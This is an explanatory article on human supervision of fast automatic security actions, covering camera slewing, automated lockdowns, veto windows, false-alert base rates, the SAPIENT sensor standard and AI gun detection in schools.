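# Human supervision of fast automatic security actions: camera slewing, lockdown signals and the power to cancel them

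## What it means to supervise a system that acts first

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an automatic system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Organisations use it for actions that come too fast or too often for a person to approve each one, such as turning a security camera, signalling a lockdown, cutting an infected computer off from its network or firing at an incoming missile. The supervisor can cancel a single action or withdraw the system's permission to act. How useful either power is depends mostly on how much time the supervisor has to use it and how often the system is wrong.

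In a hypothetical case, a ground sensor by the loading dock of an office campus reports movement, and a camera on the roof automatically turns and zooms towards the spot, a response installers call slew-to-cue. No one ordered the turn, and the operator in the control room just sees one of the pictures change. Software that searches the picture for weapons then marks a long object in a man's hands as a rifle, with a confidence score of 0.97, though he may be a contractor with a nail gun. A new line in the action stream, the running list of what the system is doing and why, announces a lockdown in 10 seconds, with a button to cancel. If the operator does nothing, the doors lock and the loudspeakers tell several hundred people to hide.

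The camera and the doors in this room follow the same rule, which is a questionable choice. *Lockdown Procedures and AI*, a page that the video-analysis company Ambient.ai updated in August 2026, advises letting routine, reversible actions run automatically under supervision, but having a person check a weapon detection before doors lock across a whole site. The advice to require a human check has some credibility because it comes from a company that sells this kind of software. The company also notes that the relevant standards set no confidence level at which an alert should start a lockdown, so each organisation has to choose its own.

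### In, on and out of the loop

Under human-in-the-loop control, the system cannot act until a person approves. Under human-on-the-loop control, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop, undo or forbid what it does. Under human-out-of-the-loop control, it acts and nobody can interfere.

The loop was originally an engineer's control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller works out a correction, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures again. In the 1970s, researchers on supervisory control, the study of people who direct a machine that handles the moment-to-moment work, added the person to the diagram. The loop vocabulary later spread through the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted armed robots into those that fire only on a human command, those that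 choose targets and fire while an operator can override them, and those that need no human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that a US weapons directive uses the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for the second class. Lawyers still use the loop vocabulary, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes "on the loop" to mean human oversight of an otherwise automated process.

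Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the metaphor in *Humanwashing*. They argue that "on the loop" usually means only that a human could step in, and doesn't specify what that person sees or can change. They also point out that when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person only receives information. An operator with a live picture but no working cancel button is in the loop in that everyday sense, without any control over the system.

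Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms and define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but they could prevent or change the result. A practical test is whether the lockdown waits when the operator steps away. If it does, the operator is in the loop; if the doors lock anyway, the operator is on it at best. An operator who must click "approve" and does so without looking is still in the loop, but Baum and Laux think a prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better.

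### Levels of automation

A finer, ten-step scale of automation came from work on undersea robots. It is named after Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how people and computers might share control of remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table follows the version that Dekker and Woods give, after Sheridan, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). The right-hand column applies the scale to the invented control room.

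| Level | What the machine does | The lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | A guard sees the man and presses the button |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every response the site has |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen offers a patrol or a lockdown |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends a lockdown |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The doors lock after a click |
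| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The doors lock in 10 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The doors lock and a notice appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The operator must open the log to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects to | The software's own rules settle whether a notice appears |
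| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The doors lock, with no notice and no way to object |

Baum and Laux argue that the most important change on this scale comes between levels 5 and 6, though the scale presents it as just another small increase in the machine's authority. At level 5 the lockdown happens only if the operator approves it, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Level 7 still counts as on-the-loop control if the supervisor can undo the action, as with a locked door but not a fired missile. From level 8 upwards, the supervisor may not know that the system has acted.

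A single level is also too coarse to describe a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) apply levels separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the control room, the sensor and the turning camera gather information, the weapon detector analyses it, a rule chooses the lockdown, and the door controller carries it out. The design that Ambient.ai recommends would leave the first two stages almost fully automatic and keep the last two at level 5.

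Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, observes that Sheridan's levels describe how much permission the machine has but give little detail about which tasks and resources that permission covers. A system that can lock one storeroom and a system that can lock a campus can both be level 6.

### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers use another pair of terms for the same distinction. Under management by consent, the automation needs the person's agreement before each important step. An Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything within its remit unless the person objects.

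The second idea predates computers. Dekker and Woods trace it to factory management, where Frederick Taylor recommended in 1911 that a manager should receive only summaries, with the unusually good and unusually bad cases already picked out. This is appealing because attention is limited and most of what happens is routine, but someone has to recognise the exceptions. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a departure from what people expect of the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly is handling it badly. A man with a rifle-shaped object is an anomaly, and software can flag it. If the object is a nail gun and the system is about to lock down the building, that is an exception, which the supervisor is there to catch but the alarm does not flag.

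Four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher tried managing traffic under proposed rules that let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when necessary. Then one aircraft lost its radio and its altitude report. One controller proposed taking command of all the incoming traffic at once, but the others objected that nobody could handle the load. The group then considered taking command of only the leading aircraft, and later just issuing a general warning. Finally, one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Early on, the controllers had too little evidence to justify taking back authority, and by the time they had enough, there would be little they could still do.

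Six people working from still pictures cannot show how often this happens. But they had no time limit, and time pressure is unlikely to have made the choice easier. The pattern also appears outside aviation. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults grow because they could not tell how their own intervention would interact with the machine's automatic corrections.

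Consent does not remove the problem, and experiments with pilots show that it has failures of its own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, requires that the person see the evidence and the uncertainty, and form a view, before seeing what the machine recommends. A fast action may not leave time for that. For on-the-loop control, the same paper proposes an "envelope", a set of reversible actions with limited consequences that a person authorises beforehand. The machine acts freely inside the envelope while a person can veto or halt it, and the person later audits a sample of its actions. A camera turn fits this description easily, but a lockdown is harder to place because staff can unlock the doors in a moment but cannot undo the fright or the call to the police.

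### Cancelling an action and revoking authority

Operators need to be able both to cancel an action, which means stopping or undoing it, and to revoke authority, which means withdrawing the system's standing permission to take a kind of action, either everywhere or for one place, device or period. A single button marked "stop" does not make clear which of these it does.

Suppose wind keeps lifting a tarpaulin beside the loading dock, and the roof camera turns towards it every two minutes. Cancelling sends the camera back, but takes the operator's attention each time. Revoking automatic turns for that camera until the evening stops the distraction, but also prevents any useful turns it would have made. Revocation should therefore be narrow, and either somebody has to remember to lift it or the system has to restore the permission at a set hour. Miller's scheme of delegation allows for this,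 since a supervisor can grant authority task by task and resource by resource. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a similar range of interventions, from a brief interruption (an alarm system stands down for a few minutes) to a change of thresholds or rules that lasts for a chosen period.

The power to forbid new lockdowns and the power to cancel a current one are not interchangeable. An order that forbids new lockdowns does not by itself unlock doors that are already shut, and cancelling a lockdown does not prevent another one a minute later, when the same man walks back past the same camera. A cancellation may also fail to reach people who have already received the alert, as at Kenwood High School, where armed police came despite the cancellation of a gun alert. *Lockdown Procedures and AI* therefore treats telling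 everyone in the chain as part of the control.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, which halts or changes single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which recalibrates or redesigns the system to prevent later harm. Revoking authority falls somewhere between the two. An operator can do it during a shift, but it helps with the actions that follow, so it remains useful when individual actions are too quick to cancel. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which no driver can veto in the moment but whose sensitivity a person can adjust beforehand. They call this anticipatory control and distinguish it from control by watching.

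### The veto window

For cancelling, everything turns on the veto window: the time between the moment the supervisor could first see an action and the moment when stopping it no longer prevents the harm. The supervisor can make a difference only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the command to take effect < veto window.*

In the control room the countdown lasts 10 seconds, and the harm begins when the loudspeakers sound. Suppose the operator needs 4 seconds to notice the new line on the screen and 8 to study the picture and decide, and the cancel command takes another 2 to reach the doors and the loudspeakers. The cancellation then takes effect after 14 seconds, 4 seconds after the announcement starts, even though the operator was awake, competent and correct. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements like this one, which make people responsible for preventing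 harm without giving them the means to do so, and which create an illusion of control.

The countdown and the window are equal here only because of how the example is built. If the line reaches the screen 3 seconds late, the window shrinks to 7 seconds while the countdown still starts at 10. When a camera turns the wrong way, the window may stay open well after the turn, because the harm comes from what the camera misses while it is pointed there. The condition also has to hold when responses are slow, since an operator who takes 9 seconds on average will miss a 10-second window quite often.

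In extreme cases, an operator has almost no time to cancel an action. Human Rights Watch quotes the military analyst Peter Singer as saying that an operator has about half a second to override C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if it has a human on the loop but supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. It seems right to classify security systems the same way, so that a system does not count as having a human on the loop if nobody can reach the cancel button in time.

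Designers can lengthen the countdown, but each added second keeps the doors open a second longer when the gunman is real. Miller allows for an agreed waiting period before the machine acts, but adds that nothing guarantees the supervisor will use it in time. Designers can also show the operator a doubtful detection before its score is high enough to trigger anything. This gives the operator more time without delaying a real lockdown, but it also means more doubtful detections to look at. Dekker and Woods found the same difficulty with alarm thresholds in general, since alarms tend to come too early to mean much or too late to be useful.

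### How many actions one person can check

Suppose the system takes 60 actions an hour and each takes the operator 30 seconds to check, including closing the record. The operator then spends 30 minutes of every hour checking. If the actions come at random moments, half of them arrive while the operator is still checking another one and have to wait, even though the operator is free half the time.

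The standard queueing formula for random arrivals and a fixed checking time gives an average wait of 15 seconds before a check begins, which is already longer than the 10-second countdown. Even with a 20-second countdown, an operator who needs 14 seconds to cancel has only 6 to spare, and about 45% of the actions will wait longer than that if the operator finishes each check before starting the next. At 90 actions an hour the average wait rises to 45 seconds, and at 120 the queue never stabilizes.

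These figures come from arithmetic, but real operators skip, skim and reorder. Some evidence from ships supports the general trend. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on automatic hazard avoidance at sea, cites a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues (2024). Operators in that study did worse supervising three vessels than one, and having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected how takeovers went. To give the operator more time, the paper suggests that the software propose one cautious manoeuvre, with a short reason, and let the operator override it at once. A building's security system might similarly lock only the outer doors while the operator looks at the picture.

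The commercial answer is to have people check fewer actions. In ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration* (2026), Jordan Hill, co-founder of the security vendor HiveWatch, writes that AI systems now manage the 90 percent of situations that follow established patterns and pass the rest to operators. Hill gives no source for the figure. If it held in the control room, the operator would check 6 actions an hour and be busy 5 percent of the time, while the other 54 actions would run unchecked. Auditing a sample later could improve the rules but could not stop any of those 54, so it matters a good deal which actions they are.

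### Why a high score does not make an alert likely to be true

The chance that an alert is true depends on how rare guns are as well as on the detector's confidence score, so the score alone is not enough to decide which actions need a person. The detector gave the nail gun 0.97, but such a score does not usually mean a 97% probability that the object is a rifle.

The quantity that matters to the operator is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real:

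*positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts).*

If *p* is the share of sightings that include a visible gun, *s* the share of those guns that the detector finds, and *f* the share of gunless sightings that set off an alert, this becomes

*positive predictive value = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p)).*

In an invented example, a large camera network records 10 million sightings a day, where one sighting is one person passing one camera. The detector raises one false alert per million sightings, which would be an excellent rate, and finds 99% of visible guns. A visible gun appears once in 100 days.

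The network then produces about 10 false alerts a day and 0.0099 true ones, so the predictive value is 0.0099 ÷ 10.0099, or about 0.1%. In 100 days the operators see about 1,000 false alerts and, very probably, one real one. Finding every gun instead of 99% of them would barely raise the predictive value, while cutting false alerts to a tenth would raise it to about 1%. An alert would be as likely to be true as false only if the detector produced just one false alert per billion sightings.

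A detector's scores can still be well calibrated, which means they match the frequencies: of all the detections it scores at 0.9, nine in ten are real. Testers check this by grouping the detections by score and counting how many in each group were guns. The result holds only for the mix of pictures in the test. Suppose the makers test the detector above on a collection in which half the pictures contain a gun. An alert there would be true about 99.9999% of the time, and a score that matched this rate would be perfectly calibrated. In the camera network, where one sighting in a billion includes a gun, the same alert from the same detector is true 0.1% of the time. The makers would have to recalibrate the score with data from the place where the detector will run, but a gun appears there only once in 100 days, so they would have very little data.

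The numbers will vary by site, and a second independent sign, such as the sound of a shot, can greatly raise the odds that an alert is real. But where true alerts are as rare as in this example, an operator who cancelled every lockdown without looking at the picture would be right about 999 times in 1,000. Until somebody brought a gun, that operator could work for months and see almost no sign of having stopped checking.

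## Cameras that turn by themselves: the SAPIENT system

Turning a camera by mistake does much less harm than locking down a building by mistake, so designers are usually willing to let a machine do it without human approval. A well-documented example is SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), which manages the sensors around a site such as a military base, a dockyard or a power station, and turns the cameras as part of that job. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research agency of the British Ministry of Defence, developed it with several companies and Durham University. Thomas, Marshall and colleagues (2016) describe an early version in *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*. They wanted to spare operators long watches in front of screens, where attention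 typically fades after 20 to 30 minutes.

### From a detection to a camera turn

SAPIENT splits the work between sensor modules and a single decision module. Each sensor module (a radar, a thermal imager, a laser scanner or a camera) analyses its own raw data and sends only short reports. The decision module combines the reports, estimates the threat and gives the sensors their next tasks. Newer documents call the sensor modules "edge nodes" and the decision module the "fusion node".

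Suppose someone crawls towards the fence at night. The radar detects the movement and, typically within a second, has a firm enough track to report the position of a probable pedestrian. A thermal imager reports a warm shape in about the same place. It gives one confidence score for whether the shape is human and another for its activity, which the software can classify as crawling, walking, loitering or climbing. Both reports include a position on the ground, so the decision module can infer that they probably refer to the same person and combine them into one track. The module also models how well each sensor performs in practice, including how often it raises false alarms.

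This lets the sensors report weaker detections than usual. Designers generally have a sensor report nothing below 50% confidence, as Thomas and colleagues note, but some SAPIENT sensors start reporting at 20%. Some invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose the odds of a person being at a given spot start at 1 to 999, and each sensor is 20 times as likely to report something when a person is there as when nobody is. One report raises the probability to about 2%, a second to 29% and a third to 89%. The odds multiply like this only if the sensors' errors are independent. A deer is warm and it moves, so it can cause false reports from the thermal imager and the radar at the same time.

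The decision module then compares the track with the zones and threats the operator has marked as important, and raises an alert once the estimated likelihood that something relevant is happening is high enough. It also compares a very large number of ways to task the sensors by how much each is expected to improve the information about the threat. For example, it may rate getting a picture of the crawling person above searching for anyone else.

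If the best option is to use a camera, the task specifies a place to look, and the camera module calculates the pan, tilt and zoom. The camera must be calibrated so that the module can match each map position to a direction and each zoom setting to a width of view. Uncertainty about the position limits how far the camera can zoom in. If the radar could be wrong by 10 metres to either side and the spot is 150 metres away, the view has to be about 2 × arctan(10 ÷ 150) = 7.6 degrees wide to be sure of including the person. A narrower view might show the person's face, but it might also miss the person entirely.

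Once the camera has turned, its own software looks for people. It uses a pedestrian detector from driver-assistance systems, because the method many video detectors use, comparing each frame with a stored background, works badly when the camera keeps moving. It also estimates the real size of each object and uses typical human measurements to filter out false alarms. In "follow mode" the camera keeps adjusting its pan, tilt and zoom to hold the person in the middle of the frame at a reasonable size, which makes the next detection more likely. Because the camera steers by its own detections, it will follow a passing guard if it detects the guard instead of the intruder.

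### What the operator sets and sees

The operator has the most influence before anything happens. The operator or installer draws zones on a map, ranks them, and specifies which threats matter in each, such as people but not vehicles. In the demonstration that Thomas and colleagues describe, a high-priority zone ran along the fence, a lower-priority zone covered the entrance, and people in a third, "allowed" zone did not set off alerts. An advanced operator can also tell the module how to weigh searching for new threats against locating or identifying a known one. If nobody sets anything, the system uses a standard plan for protecting one boundary.

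The operator can change all this live, but a bad setting is hard to notice because its effect is a missing alert. An operator who marks the car park as allowed at noon and forgets about it will get no alert from there at midnight.

During the shift, the operator sees an aerial photograph of the site marked with detected activity, both threatening and harmless. Red cones show where the decision module has pointed the cameras. Beside the map is a ranked list of alerts, each with a short description and, where available, a snapshot. Together these make a fairly good action stream, since the operator can see both a camera's turn and the alert that probably explains it.

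The system also warns the operator when its assessment of possible threats is very uncertain, for example because of a gap in coverage. Without that warning, a quiet screen could mean that nobody is there or that no sensor covers the area. Sensors report tampering and their own blind spots, such as a van parked in front of the lens. A complete sensor failure is harder to detect. The *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) recommends that every device send a status message at least once a minute. The system closes the connection after 60 seconds of silence, so the map could show coverage that no longer exists for most of that minute.

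### The cost of looking away

Thomas and colleagues give an example of a site with too few cameras. It has two zones, a "secure area" and a less important power cabinet, and two cameras that can turn. At first, one camera searches each zone. A possible threat then appears at the power cabinet. As the system confirms the threat, the decision module turns the secure area's camera towards the cabinet as well, to help locate the intruder and take pictures.

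Now no camera is watching the more important zone, and the chance that it contains an unseen intruder grows with every second. Eventually, the decision module sends one camera back to check the secure area while the other stays on the cabinet. The module lets a camera turn away from a known threat only if it predicts that this will reduce the overall uncertainty and if the move fits the operator's strategy. This sequence results from the general calculation, given the zones and priorities, rather than from a rule someone wrote for it.

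A simple model, which is not SAPIENT's own, shows how the risk grows. If intruders arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that at least one has entered the unwatched zone after *t* hours is

*1 − e^(−r × t).*

If one intruder arrives every 100 hours on average, there is about a 0.03% chance that another will arrive while a camera looks away for two minutes. That seems a small risk to take for a good picture of somebody breaking into a power cabinet.

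But the formula holds only if intruders arrive independently of where the cameras are pointing. That may be true of people who wander in by mistake, but a burglar can send an accomplice to the power cabinet to draw the camera away. If one in five people at the cabinet were decoys, each with a partner ready to enter the secure area as soon as the camera turned, the chance of missing an intruder would be about 20%, roughly 600 times as high as the formula gives. Turning the camera toward a decoy would be a mistake even if every detection were correct.

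So a camera turn is only partly reversible. The operator can quickly send the camera back, but cannot recover a view that no camera recorded. Possible remedies are to keep a fixed camera on the main zone or to forbid the decision module from leaving that zone uncovered. The first would require more equipment, and the second would mean fewer pictures of the cabinet.

### What the demonstration tested

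Thomas and colleagues also report a live demonstration with people playing the intruders. The organisers set up two turning cameras, three thermal imagers, four radars and four laser scanners around a fenced area, and placed shipping containers so that neither camera could see all of it. In the last and hardest scenario, intruders attacked both sides at once and disabled a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal imager, which left one whole side of the fence uncovered.

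The three sensors reported the tampering, and the decision module directed a camera and a radar to cover the gap. Both still turned back to the entrance now and then. Thomas and colleagues call this a "calculated risk" that nothing significant would happen in the unprotected area meanwhile.

The demonstration was meant to show that the idea was feasible and to reveal practical problems. It collected no performance figures, not even counts of missed intruders or false alerts. The site had far more overlapping sensors than a real one would, and nobody saved video or took screenshots from the turning cameras on the day. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) describes the demonstrations as having "comprehensively validated" the system's ability to run without a human constantly at the controls, which is too strong a claim without performance figures.

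The demonstration also provides very little evidence about supervision, because it tested whether the system could manage alone. Dstl's *Plug and play autonomous sensors* stresses that the system cued its sensors, combined their reports and made up for the damaged ones "all without human control". This leaves open whether an operator would have noticed a bad camera turn in time to reverse it, and whether the system reduces the operator's workload, which is its main selling point.

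### From fences to drones

SAPIENT has since become an open standard, BSI Flex 335, which is free to download. Dstl's *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard* (2024) dates the first version to July 2023 and the second to 31 March 2024. The second version lets several SAPIENT networks report to a higher one, as military units do, and covers sensors on moving vehicles. Dstl's *SAPIENT Proto Files*, a set of message definitions for programmers, carries a notice that a BSI Flex is not a full British Standard and will probably change as people use it.

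According to its publisher, the standards body BSI (2024), the SAPIENT standard sets the structure, format and content of messages but does not specify particular sensors. Compliance therefore lets a radar from one company pass its detections to a decision module from another, but it doesn't guarantee that the detections are reliable.

SAPIENT is now used mainly against drones. The British government's guidance page *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* says that the Ministry of Defence has adopted SAPIENT as its standard for counter-drone technology, and that the system can assign sensors and "effectors", devices such as jammers that act on a target, at machine speed. So the same kind of message that turns a camera can now direct a device that brings down a drone. Dstl's *Security breach averted* reports that Dutch forces used SAPIENT-compliant equipment to intercept numerous unauthorised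 drones during the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025.

Sources disagree about whether NATO has adopted SAPIENT. In September 2023, Janes, a defence publisher, reported a plan for a formal NATO standardisation agreement, which 14 countries were to approve in a process starting in 2024. The British guidance page now refers to a standardisation recommendation, a weaker instrument, that has yet to be adopted. Military Embedded Systems' *Radar-processing software used in counter-UAS exercise supports NATO open standard* (2026) and Cambridge Pixel's *What is SAPIENT?* both describe SAPIENT as already adopted, but they amount to one source because the first relies on a report from Cambridge Pixel, which sells SAPIENT software.

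According to the later account, Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* (October 2026), SAPIENT is still moving through a multiyear NATO process. This account seems more likely to be right because it draws on a US Army news release. NATO countries are already using SAPIENT, however. In August 2026, engineers used it to link sensors, jammers and command systems at Baltic Trust, an exercise in Latvia with 650 people from 24 nations.

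### How a task starts, stops or fails

The interface document by Marshall and colleagues sets out the messages in detail. According to Dstl's *SAPIENT interface control document* web page, BSI Flex 335 has replaced that version and differs from it in places, so some of the rules below may not match the current standard.

A task message contains an identifying number, a control word and, usually, either a region to watch or a single command. The "lookAt" command, for example, makes a camera suspend its current task, look briefly at a location and then resume the task. The camera reports either a detection or "Nothing found", though such a result applies only to the moment of the look.

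There are four control words:

| Control word | What the sensor does |
|---|---|
| Start | Begins the task, or resumes a paused one |
| Stop | Ends the task, deletes it and returns to the previous task |
| Pause | Suspends the task, keeps it for later and returns to the previous task |
| Default | Drops all other tasks and returns to its default one |

The sensor has to acknowledge every task. It can accept or reject the task, and later report that it completed it or tried and failed. It can also give a reason for a refusal or failure. These replies matter to the supervisor because a command on the screen does not prove that the camera has moved. A display that showed the camera as turned as soon as the decision module sent the task would sometimes be wrong.

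"Stop" cancels one task but does not revoke authority. To revoke authority, the operator has to change what the decision module takes into account. The interface document allows for a region in which a sensor ignores detections, which would keep the tarpaulin from repeatedly drawing the roof camera. A task can also carry an end time, so the restriction could expire automatically.

Some requests go in the other direction, from a sensor to the decision module. A sensor may need permission before it changes how it works, for example before a laser scanner stops tracking people to make a detailed scan of a dropped bag. The decision module can reject the request and tell the sensor to repeat it in, say, 10 seconds. The approval comes from software rather than a person, so this only resembles human-in-the-loop control.

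The interface document also allows the operator to override the decision module, and gives control of an effector as an example of when a person in the loop may be necessary. On ordinary security cameras, the joystick usually takes priority over automatic tracking. Moving it suspends tracking, which on many models resumes once the operator hasn't touched the controls for a set time.

The timer can run out while the operator is still using the camera. Suppose it runs for 30 seconds and the operator turns the camera to a doorway to wait for someone to come out. The operator has no reason to touch the joystick while watching, so after 30 seconds the camera swings away. It would be safer to keep the camera in place until the operator releases it, but if the operator forgot, it might stay pointed at the doorway all night. A countdown on the screen, with a button to extend it, would solve most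 of this problem.

### Turning straight towards a gunshot

Simpler systems turn a camera directly on the word of one sensor, without combining several reports first. Acoustic gunshot sensors are a common example. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so it reaches two microphones at slightly different times unless the source is equally far from both. For a distant shot and two microphones a distance *d* apart, the delay is

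*delay = d × cos(angle) ÷ 343,*

where the angle is measured from the line that joins the microphones. With microphones 1 metre apart, the delay ranges from zero, for a shot from straight ahead, to about 2.9 milliseconds, for a shot from the side. One pair cannot tell a shot in front from one behind, but a third microphone off the line can settle this. Sensors spread across a site can also estimate the position of the shot, and the camera then turns to that position or to the nearest view that the installer has stored.

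The sound of a shot 200 metres away takes about 0.6 seconds to arrive. If the camera then needs 2 seconds to turn, a shooter who runs at 5 metres per second will be 13 metres from where they fired. The camera therefore has to start with a wide view, and it will often show people running away, which does not show who fired.

Such a system makes sense because a shot is urgent, turning a camera is easy, and the picture provides the second piece of evidence that the sensor lacks. The drawback is again that the camera loses the view it had before it turned. An echo can send the camera the wrong way, and a firework, which anyone can buy, can turn cameras toward one side of a building and away from the other.

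### People follow the cue too

An automatic turn moves the operator's attention along with the camera. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull studied this kind of effect in *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999). In two experiments, people searched for targets hidden in a landscape while monitoring a second task on a display, which cued the locations of some targets. The cues helped people find expected targets but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene.

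These people were looking for objects in simulated terrain, without a camera being turned for them. The harm may well be larger with a turning camera, because a person who sees a cue on a display can still look at the rest of the scene, whereas an operator whose only camera has turned away cannot. Other screens help only if the operator keeps looking at them.

The kind of error a cueing system makes also matters. In 2009, Chen and Terrence reported a simulation in which one person worked as a vehicle's gunner and a robot operator at the same time. An aid pointed out possible targets for the gunner, and it either raised many false alarms or missed many targets. People who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did worse with the aid that raised false alarms, while people who rated themselves as poor at it did worse with the aid that missed targets.

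People in the first group may have stopped trusting an aid they could have used because it gave so many false alarms, while those in the second group may have relied on the aid so heavily that they missed whatever it missed. If so, no single threshold for turning a camera will suit everybody in a control room. SAPIENT's method of collecting weak detections and suppressing the ones that other sensors contradict could reduce both false alarms and missed detections, but confirming this would have required performance figures from the demonstration.

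### Checking an alarm with a camera first

A system can also turn a camera as a test before doing something more drastic. Fonseca, Dias and colleagues (2022), in *A Low-Cost Multi-Agent System for Physical Security in Smart Buildings*, built a small prototype around this idea. They divided a model shop floor into four sectors, put cheap movement, temperature and humidity sensors in each, and added two turning cameras and a small firefighting robot. One camera could cover all four sectors, and the other only Sectors 2 and 3.

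In the first scenario, sensors in Sector 3 reported unusual heat and low humidity, which could mean a fire. The system turned both cameras to Sector 3 instead of sounding the fire alarm, and they showed no flames. The temperature then fell, and the system took no further action. The check used a few seconds of camera time and avoided a false fire alarm.

But the sensors in Sectors 2 and 4 had also reported movement, and the cameras turned to the possible fire first. The only camera that could see Sector 4 was pointed at Sector 3. This is the same trade-off as at SAPIENT's power cabinet, and here there turned out to be no fire.

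The second scenario combined a fire with an intruder. Sector 3 received a lockdown signal, after which the system treated any movement there as an intruder. When sensors in the sector detected movement, the system raised the intruder alarm at once, before any camera had looked. Sector 2 then reported unusual heat, and the cameras divided the work. The system triggered the fire alarm and suppressors and sent the robot to put out the fire only after the first camera detected flames in Sector 2.

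So the prototype checked the fire before acting but did not check the intruder, and it did not use a camera to decide on the lockdown. This makes some sense, because nobody should be moving in a locked sector, while a hot machine can easily produce a temperature reading like that of a fire. But a cleaner who had not heard about the lockdown would have set off the intruder alarm too. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the system can "significantly reduce" costly false alarms, which is a strong claim to base on two staged scenarios and one false alarm. They report the order of events but no error rates.

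A designer could put the same kind of check in front of a lockdown. In the invented camera network from the previous section, about 0.1% of gun alerts were real. Suppose a second camera turns to view the object from another angle, and this check rejects 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the real ones. The operators would then see about 1 false alert a day instead of 10, but only about 0.9% of the remaining alerts would be real. The check would also delay the lockdown by a few seconds when a gun was real, and for one real gun in 20 the doors would not lock unless somebody overruled the check.

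## A lockdown set off by a clarinet

School camera systems that detect guns usually have a person check the image before anything serious happens. That did not prevent a lockdown at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, on 9 December 2025, when a student held a clarinet like a rifle. To people in a building, a system with a human reviewer can look much like one that acts automatically.

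SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* cites a May 2026 survey in which roughly a quarter of US school districts reported using AI to watch their cameras for weapons or fights.

### From a picture to a lockdown

The detector is software that labels the objects in each frame from a school's existing cameras. It cannot find a gun hidden in a backpack. When something looks like a gun, the software sends a still picture or a short clip to a reviewer, who works for either the vendor or the school. If the reviewer rejects the alert, it normally goes no further. If the reviewer confirms it, the system can lock doors, start announcements and summon the police, depending on what the school has connected.

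Omnilert, one of the main vendors, advertises detection in a fraction of a second, a human check in as little as three seconds and a response two seconds later. These are the seller's best-case times. The response can include dispatching police, locking doors and sounding alarms. Schools can also check the alerts themselves instead of using Omnilert's reviewers, as Igbonoba reports in *AI in School Security* (2025).

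ZeroEyes, the vendor that Lawton Chiles uses, has its own reviewers in an operations centre. The company told Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the reviewers have no live feed from the cameras and that their screens stay blank until the software finds a possible gun. After the review, alerts go automatically to the local police. The whole process supposedly takes less than five seconds, which leaves reviewers very little time to look at the image.

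A third vendor, VOLT AI, lets its reviewers see more by replaying a few seconds from before and after the detection, according to WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026). It is less clear who decides what happens next. In The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, the safety chief of a Maryland district assures families that VOLT takes no action on its own and that trained school staff decide on any response. VOLT's founder, Dmitry Sokolowski, told the same newspaper that a reviewer decides whether the threat is real, and that the alert then goes directly to the school or to an emergency call centre. By his account, an alert sent to the call centre could bring police before anyone at the school has seen the picture.

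Sokolowski also told WTOP News that the review ensures no false positives reach the school or the emergency services. That is hard to reconcile with Igbonoba's report that the Robinson school district in Texas, a VOLT customer, received alerts about a toy gun at a basketball game, a prop sword from a theatre and a colour guard's dummy rifle.

In all three products, the vendor's or school's reviewer is in the loop, since no alert goes out without that person's approval. The steps after approval can run automatically, so the school's principal is on the loop at best. At Omnilert's advertised speed, the principal would have about two seconds between the reviewer's confirmation and the response. That is too little time to open a picture, recognise a clarinet and cancel a lockdown, so for the principal, the decision of a reviewer in another state is effectively another automatic step.

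### What a lockdown does to the doors

*Lockdown Procedures and AI* explains that a lockdown command stops ordinary badges from opening doors with electronic locks and overrides the timetable that keeps those doors unlocked during the day. It should not stop anyone from leaving, because people may have to escape a fire or an attacker who is already inside.

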